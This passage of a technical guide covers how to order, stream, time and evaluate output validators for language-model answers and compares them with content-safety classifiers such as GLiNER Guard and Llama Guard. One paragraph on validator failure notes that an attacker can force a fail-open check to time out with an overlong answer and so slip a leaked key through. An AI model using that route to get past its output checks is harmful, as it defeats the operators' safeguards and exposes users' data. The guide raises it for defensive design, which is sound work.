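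Repairs can also introduce problems. For example, if a groundedness check replaces an unsupported sentence with text from an old ticket, it may add another customer's phone number to an answer that had already passed the privacy check.

### A workable order

These conflicts suggest the following order:

1. Confirm that the model finished writing, and decode any structured output.
2. Search for credentials and block the output if there are any.
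3. Compare the answer with its sources, before redacting either, and make any repairs.
4. Search the repaired text for credentials again, then check its personal data against what the recipient may see.
5. Validate the schema and the relations between fields on the exact version that will go out.
6. Save only that version in logs and in the conversation history.

The third step creates a privacy risk if another company runs the groundedness check, because that company receives the unredacted text. The shop could instead use a model on its own hardware, or replace the sensitive details in both texts with matching numbered placeholders before sending them. It should also make sure the judge returns only a verdict, because Ahrend and colleagues found during development that a judge could write overly long responses that risked leaking the data again.

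Products don't always support this order. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* sets a fixed order for input checks, with pattern matching first, then masking by Presidio, and language-model judges later. If outputs were checked in the same order, a groundedness judge would receive text with the names already masked. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* lets developers choose the order and pass the edited text from one step to the next.

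The groundedness check also needs the right sources. By default, LiteLLM sends Amazon's service only the model's answer, so the check never blocks anything. An optional setting adds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as the source. If the shop puts retrieved passages elsewhere in the conversation, the check still won't receive them.

### How false alarms add up

An output that must pass several checks has several chances to fail. If *k* independent checks each have a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of clean outputs that at least one of them stops is

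1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If four checks each wrongly flag 1% of clean outputs, independently of one another, together they flag 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. Of the 995,000 clean outputs in the shop's million, they would stop about 39,000, compared with 9,950 for one check. The combined rate is lower if the checks tend to flag the same outputs, but it can't fall below 1%. It reaches its maximum of 4% if no two checks ever flag the same clean output.

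To keep the combined rate at 1%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.25%. Each check looks for a different error, so requiring two to agree makes little sense here, although it would also reduce false alarms. For example, a leaked phone number can be grounded and fit the schema.

Adding checks to every route makes mistaken stops much more likely. If an agent makes 20 tool calls and each goes through four independent checks with a 1% false-positive rate, there is a 55% chance that at least one check stops the task by mistake. It may be better to run only the relevant checks at each point, such as a credential search on tool results and a schema check on tool arguments.

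### How long the checks take

Checks take from under a millisecond to several seconds. The figures below come from Jathanna, *LLM-Redactor* (2026) and *PRvL* (2025), which used different hardware and texts, so only large differences between the figures are informative.

| Check | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns for personal data | 0.25 milliseconds | Jathanna |
| Named-entity recognition with spaCy | 24.6 milliseconds | Jathanna |
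| Redaction based on named entities | 14 to 28 milliseconds | *LLM-Redactor* |
| The same, plus rephrasing by a small language model | 1.7 to 2.5 seconds | *LLM-Redactor* |
| Redaction written by a language model | 1.5 to 7.9 seconds per 150 tokens | *PRvL* |

Developers often run fast checks first so that a slow one can skip outputs they have already blocked. This saves little time when nearly every output passes. If fast checks block 2% of outputs, putting them before a 1.5-second judge saves an average of 0.03 seconds per output.

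The saving is much larger if the fast check selects which outputs go to the judge. If the fast check takes 25 milliseconds and sends 5% of outputs to the judge, checking takes 0.1 seconds on average. This works for credentials, where patterns can find candidates, but less well for groundedness, since no simple pattern separates supported claims from unsupported ones.

Running checks in parallel limits the delay to that of the slowest one. This suits checks that only pass or block the text. A check that edits the text has to finish before later checks can examine the new version.

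### Streaming with a delay buffer

Chat products usually stream their answers, which means that users see the text while the model is still writing. A validator can't take back text that someone has already read. The default settings handle this differently, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* and LiteLLM's guide:

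| Product | Default | Faster or safer option |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | Shows nothing until all checks finish | Stream immediately and check at the same time |
| LiteLLM with Amazon's checks | Shows nothing until the check finishes | Stream immediately and check during or after |
| AWS Bedrock | Checks each part before sending it | Send each part immediately and check in the background |
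| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Sends each part, then checks it | Check each part before sending it |

Bedrock can't mask personal data in its faster mode, because the text may already have gone out.

A delay buffer is a compromise that holds back a short piece of text until it passes a check. NVIDIA's library collects 200 tokens at a time and checks them together with the previous 50 for context. If the model generates 50 tokens per second, the user waits four seconds to see any text.

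The overlap helps detect a leak but may not prevent all of it, even in the safer mode. Suppose a phone number spans tokens 198 to 207. The first check receives only the start of the number and passes it, so the user sees "+1 202". The second check receives the whole number and blocks the rest.

A buffer that always holds back the newest tokens avoids this. If the longest item to detect has *L* tokens, the buffer should hold each token until the next *L* − 1 have arrived and passed the check. For a 20-token key at 50 tokens per second, the delay is about 0.4 seconds. A 1,000-token private key would need a 20-second delay, but such keys start with a recognisable header line, so the validator can block as soon as the header appears.

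Some checks need the text around an item as well as the item itself. For example, a phone number may be recognisable only from the words after it. Guardrails AI's *How we rewrote LLM streaming to deal with validation failures* describes a design in which each validator waits until it has enough text to check, which is about a sentence for personal data. The validators then edit the text independently, and software merges their edits. According to Guardrails AI's *Handling fix results for streaming*, the merge can garble the text where two edits overlap.

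#### Fast and slow checks

*SentGuard* (2026), a paper on a content-safety classifier, gives formulas for the total delay that apply equally to other checks. Suppose an answer has *N* tokens in *M* sentences or shorter pieces, the model writes *v* tokens per second, and each check takes *D* seconds. The time until the whole answer has passed is:

- *N*/*v* + *D* with one check at the end
- *N*/*v* + *MD* if the model pauses while each piece is checked
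- *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *N*/(*Mv*)) + *D* if each check runs while the model writes the next piece

The paper's average answer has 160 tokens in 16 pieces. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the results are:

| Method | Check takes 0.036 seconds | Check takes 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 3.2 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Pause for each piece | 3.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
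| Check while writing the next piece | 3.2 seconds | 8.2 seconds |

The fast check adds almost no delay when it runs alongside the model, and the user sees the first words after about a quarter of a second. The slow check can't keep up with the model, so the full answer takes more than twice as long as with one check at the end. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes the same limit for checks on single tokens: once the buffer is in use, text appears at the speed of the model or the check, whichever is slower.

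Repeated checks can also require more computation. With buffering turned off, LiteLLM by default checks all the text generated so far after every fifth chunk. A 100-chunk answer then needs 20 checks, which together process 10.5 times the length of the answer.

The shop could therefore search for credentials and personal data during streaming and run the groundedness check at the end. The customer might briefly see a wrong refund rule, which the shop can correct on the screen, but a correction can't undo the disclosure of another customer's phone number. Structured records don't need streaming, because the receiving program can't safely act on an incomplete refund record.

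### When a validator fails

A check can also crash, time out or lose its connection. The system must then either pass the output unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed). OpenAI's library fails open by default, treating a check that couldn't run as one that found nothing, but its strict mode raises an error instead. LiteLLM's connection to Amazon's checks fails closed if the service is unreachable. WSO2's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail* can be set to fail open.

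Suppose the shop's leak detector is unavailable 0.1% of the time. Out of a million outputs, 1,000 would go unchecked, and about five of those would contain a leak. Failing closed would stop those five leaks but also block about 995 clean replies. With four checks that fail independently at this rate, at least one would be down for about 35 hours a year.

These averages assume that failures are random. An attacker may be able to cause a failure, for example by getting the model to write an answer so long that the check times out. If the system fails open, the attacker can then get a leaked key past the validator whenever they like.

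The right choice depends on the error the check is meant to catch. A credential search should fail closed, and the shop can run it on its own servers to avoid depending on an outside service. Schema validation should also fail closed, because a bad record could trigger a wrong payment. For personal data, a simple pattern detector could take over while the main one is down, although it would miss most names. If the groundedness check is down, the shop might send a general answer with a note that it is unchecked, but pass anything about refunds to an employee.

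Failing closed works only if the system detects the failure, and it wouldn't have detected Azure's bug on long texts. To catch such failures, the shop can regularly send each validator an output it should block, such as one with a fake key, an invented phone number or a false refund rule, and raise an alarm if the validator lets it through.

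## How these failures differ from those of content-safety classifiers

Like output validators, content-safety classifiers sometimes pass bad text and flag good text, but the errors differ in their causes, their consequences and the tests that can reveal them. GLiNER Guard, which Minko and colleagues released in May 2026, is useful for comparing the two because one model does both jobs.

### One model for both tasks

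GLiNER Guard processes a text once and returns two kinds of result. It labels the whole text as safe or unsafe, and it marks names, addresses and other personal data as spans. Minko and colleagues trained it on 467,273 examples, 23% of which had labelled spans. Its largest version, Omni, has 209 million parameters and averages an F1 of 76.9% on public safety tests. Here it is next to two classifiers with 8 billion parameters each:

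| Test | GLiNER Guard Omni | Llama Guard 3 | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 79.8% | 77.2% | 86.4% |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 74.6% | 66.1% | 80.4% |
| StrongReject, prompts | 99.7% | 98.5% | 100% |
| PolyGuard, prompts | 71.7% | 68.5% | 85.8% |
| PolyGuard, responses | 58.9% | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| Average | 76.9% | 75.3% | 86.4% |

The averages overstate all three models' performance because StrongReject contains only harmful requests, so false alarms can't lower the scores on it. Without StrongReject, Omni averages 71.3% and YuFeng-XGuard 83.0%.

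Omni trails YuFeng-XGuard most, by 20 percentage points, on the responses in PolyGuard, a multilingual collection. This gap matters here because output checks examine responses. Larger classifiers also do worse on responses than on prompts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 classifiers in *TRACE* and found an average F1 of 75.8% on prompts and 70.5% on final responses.

GLiNER Guard's main advantage is speed. A version with 147 million parameters handled 193.6 requests per second on one data-centre graphics card, and 99% of them took no more than 0.9 seconds. When handling one request at a time, it took 0.020 seconds per request, compared with 0.051 for YuFeng-XGuard and 0.744 for WildGuard, another large classifier.

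Minko and colleagues also built a cascade, in which this small version sends a text to YuFeng-XGuard whenever its own confidence is below a threshold. The results on PolyGuard's responses were:

| Set-up | Responses sent to YuFeng-XGuard | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Small version alone | None | 49.1% |
| Cascade, threshold 0.95 | 35% | 65.0% |
| Cascade, threshold 0.99 | 58% | 70.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | All | 79.2% |

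Even with the higher threshold, the cascade scored nine points below YuFeng-XGuard. The small version must therefore have misclassified some responses with at least 99% confidence, so the cascade never sent them to the large model. On ordinary traffic, where most text is plainly harmless, the cascade would probably send a smaller share to the large model.

### What settles a dispute

If a validator passes the blender answer with the other customer's phone number in it, the shop's account records show whose number it is, so nobody can reasonably dispute the error. But if a content-safety classifier blocks a local news summary because a resident in it calls the mayor useless at the job, the error is harder to establish. Whether the remark is harassment or fair criticism depends on the policy, which may not cover it.

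*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes this problem at Cisco. The public definition of harassment, the handbook for human labellers and the classifier prompt contradicted each other on questions such as criticism of public figures. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 label 392 test conversations under six definitions of each harm. For non-violent crime, the labels differed between definitions on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. The category is broad, and a short definition doesn't settle whether it includes, for example, copyright infringement. For hate speech, which has clearer limits, the labels differed on only 3 to 20 of every 1,000.

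Cisco's remedy was a much longer policy for each harm, with over 300 lines on harassment alone. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57, but greater agreement doesn't show that a policy classifies the right content as harmful.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) examined why models disagree. They gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the policy of the social network Bluesky and asked which rules supported each decision. The models tended to cite the same rules when they agreed about a post, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their citation counts, but the correlation fell to 0.58 when they disagreed. For posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions.

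The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also found inconsistent policies across benchmarks and classifiers. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which describes a Polish classifier, treats safety as a matter of social consensus, placing a text in a harmful category if at least 60% of annotators do.

Annotators can agree closely on harm labels, however. Two members of Majumdar's team independently labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts as safe or unsafe and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. The two people who rated the sensitivity of personal data in REDACT reached only 0.25.

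Labels for personal data can also depend on a policy, as Hsu and Berlin's relabelling showed. Annotators seem to disagree most about details that identify someone indirectly. In *MultiGraSCCo* (2026), a collection of clinical texts, annotators agreed with an F1 of 0.86 on mentions of medical staff but only 0.33 on a person's social or criminal history, a category with just 14 examples. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) reports better agreement, with annotators recording matching values in over 90% of comparisons.

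Account records can show whose phone number appears in an answer, but only a policy can establish whether a pharmacist's job or a public helpline's number needs protection. Structured output differs most clearly from content safety, because the schema determines whether "one" is an acceptable quantity.

### Spans and whole texts

GLiNER Guard's worst errors on personal data come from marking the parts of an address as separate spans. Merging the parts in software raised Omni's F1 on addresses from 6.6% to 54.6%. The model's safety results can't contain this error, because a safe-or-unsafe label covers the whole text.

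The remedy also has no counterpart in content-safety classifiers. A simple rule can join a street to a city, but Minko and colleagues needed a much larger model to improve safety verdicts on responses.

Whole-text labels have a different weakness in that they don't show which sentence caused the problem. If a classifier blocks a 500-word plot summary because of one quoted threat, the developer can't use the label to find that sentence, remove it and send the rest.

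People disagree about boundaries too. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) studied 24,939 customer-service texts in six languages, nearly all of which two annotators had labelled independently. The annotators marked exactly the same personal data in only 59.1% of the texts. When they chose the same boundaries, they also chose the same type 96.7% of the time. Kulshreshtha and colleagues conclude that the annotators mostly disagreed about boundaries, such as whether a country code belongs to a phone number. But the 96.7% figure excludes anything only one annotator marked, so it doesn't measure how often they disagreed about whether something was personal data at all.

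These disputes affect published scores. When the researchers replaced the benchmark's official labels with an expert reviewer's, one annotator's F1 score fell by 4.95 points overall and 7.55 in Hindi, even though the annotations were the same. This was partly because the official labels were often copies of that annotator's.

Some output validators judge a whole output instead of flagging spans. A schema check can reject a whole record, and some groundedness checks give one verdict per answer. Some content-safety classifiers explain their whole-text verdicts, but in TRACE the explanations identified the relevant text poorly, with a token F1 of at most 14.9%, perhaps partly because they paraphrased the text instead of quoting it.

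### What the check needs besides the output

If the shop's groundedness check doesn't receive the refund policy, it can't tell whether the 60-day rule is invented. Extra documents, by contrast, may cause a content-safety classifier to miss unsafe content it would otherwise have caught.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful requests, adding five harmless Wikipedia passages to each request, as a retrieval system might. This changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the classifiers judged responses, the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. A single passage had almost as much effect as several.

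The shop should therefore send its retrieved pages to the groundedness check but usually leave them out of the content-safety classifier's input. If the classifier has to receive the full prompt, the shop should test it with retrieved pages included.

Whether text is harmful depends partly on context. "Yes, twice as much is fine" could be about sugar or sleeping pills. Berlin and Swanda therefore label whole conversations, with separate labels for the user's intent and the content. If a user asks a chatbot to summarise a forum thread full of abuse, the summary may contain harassment even though the user intended none. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model refuses, the intent is harmful but the output isn't.

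A classifier may also need the policy as input. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that general-purpose models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard benefited much less. Its F1 on random Bluesky posts was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap. Meta designed Llama Guard for conversations with AI models, which may explain some of its trouble with social-media posts.

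Some output validators, by contrast, need only the output. A pattern can recognise an AWS key identifier without any sources or account records.

### What a missed error costs

The harm from a missed error varies widely among output validators. A shop can replace a leaked access key, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's phone number. If the model misstates a refund rule, the shop might lose the price of a blender.

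If a content-safety classifier misses encouragement to self-harm, someone could be injured or die. Other misses, such as a mild insult, do little damage. The worst errors by privacy and grounding validators can cause similarly serious harm. A leaked address could lead a violent former partner to someone's home, and an ungrounded answer about a drug could lead to a patient being poisoned.

Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on the setting as much as on the type of check. Minko and colleagues divided their Russian-language test for personal data into nine settings. In seven of them, including banking and recruitment, they consider misses more harmful than false alarms. In the other two, which cover ordinary conversation, people seldom share personal data, and false alarms are the bigger problem. An F1 score can't reflect this difference because it counts a miss and a false alarm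 equally.

### What a false alarm costs

If a content-safety classifier blocks an explanation of how to "kill" a frozen computer process, the user sees an obvious refusal and can rephrase the question. A personal-data validator that masks a shop's helpline number instead gives the customer a damaged answer. Damage from editing can be harder to notice, especially when software deletes a correct sentence, as it often did in Mulakkayala and colleagues' repair study.

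The computer-process example comes from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), whose classifier wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. Other measured rates vary widely:

- Llama Guard rejected 1.8% of 1,805 harmless prompts in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), although the researchers had chosen 1,000 of them to provoke over-blocking.
- The Granite classifier flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three, according to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026).
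- Haiku, a small Anthropic model, flagged 18.8% of the non-toxic comments in a collection of news-site discussions and caught 65.1% of the toxic ones, according to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026).

Classifiers also differ in which error they make more often. In TRACE, Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma erred mostly by flagging safe text, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard erred mostly by missing unsafe text. A developer who switches from Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4 could therefore get fewer false alarms but miss more unsafe text.

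Too many false alarms can eventually cause misses as well. Berlin and Swanda report that customers turn off a moderation system that blocks too many legitimate conversations.

Like content-safety classifiers, output validators can be misled by appearances. Hsu and Berlin's labelling rules include the sentence "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", in which an order number has the form of a valid card number. The damage can overlap too, since a validator that blocks an entire answer over one phone number also produces a refusal. On Bluesky, however, a false alarm may only attach an unwarranted label to a post.

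The costs of the two errors determine where to set the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an output is bad, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Passing the output has an expected cost of *pM*, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. The check should therefore act when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

Suppose masking a harmless phone number costs the shop $2 in extra customer service, and leaking a stranger's number costs $198. The validator should mask any number with more than a 1% chance of being a stranger's. If blocking a harmless answer costs $20 and passing a harmful one costs $180, a content-safety classifier should block any answer with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. The same calculation works for both checks, but only if their scores match real probabilities, and many detectors' scores don't.

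### Accidents and deliberate attempts

The phone number appeared in the blender answer by accident, and invented refund rules and malformed records are usually accidents too. With content-safety classifiers, users more often seek the harmful output deliberately and disguise a request until it gets through. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic may therefore be far too low for these users.

A developer can't assume that every leak is accidental or that every harmful answer was requested. Some people try to extract other customers' data or a company's keys, and the user who got the abusive forum summary didn't ask for abuse.

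Typing mistakes can also cause false alarms in a classifier built to recognise distorted text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a Russian and English classifier trained partly on such text. It flagged 1.6% of harmless requests in normal spelling and 26.2% of those typed with the wrong keyboard layout, a mistake people often make when they switch between the Russian and Latin alphabets.

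### Which evaluation practices carry over

Writing a detailed policy before labelling anything helps with both kinds of check. Berlin and Swanda did this for harmful content, and Berlin and Hsu did it for personal data. Both the policy and the test set should include difficult harmless cases. Oblakov and colleagues matched harmful prompts with harmless ones on related subjects, such as drugs and pharmacology. A test of a card-number detector could similarly pair card numbers with order numbers.

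Base rates matter as much for output validators as for content-safety classifiers. In Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark, only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, and GPT-5.6 had a precision of 0.31 on them. Of the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 83.7% were unsafe, and the model's precision was 0.87. However, these figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the safe random posts and about 75% of the safe labelled posts, which were presumably much harder to recognise as safe.

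The same benchmark shows why it is useful to compare a model's score with the score from flagging everything. On the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the models that Majumdar and colleagues compared had an F1 of 0.92, which looks excellent, but flagging every post gives 0.91.

Small differences in test software can also distort results for either kind of check. Oblakov and colleagues ran their classifier on the same 945 responses with two test programs. One program produced 15 more false alarms and one more miss than the other. Because only 6.5% of the responses were harmful, these extra errors lowered precision from 69% to 57%.

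Other evaluation practices don't transfer between content-safety classifiers and output validators. Exact-span scoring doesn't apply to a classifier that returns one label per text. Counting correct verdicts is enough to evaluate a classifier that only blocks, but evaluating a validator that edits also requires testing whether the remaining answer is accurate and useful.

Planting errors works better for output validators than for content-safety classifiers. If the shop inserts another customer's phone number into an answer, it knows that the answer contains a leak, but annotators may disagree about whether an inserted harsh remark about the mayor breaks the policy.

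Majority votes among annotators are more suitable for content safety than for privacy. A content-safety policy may depend on what most people consider harmful, but a vote can't establish who owns a phone number.
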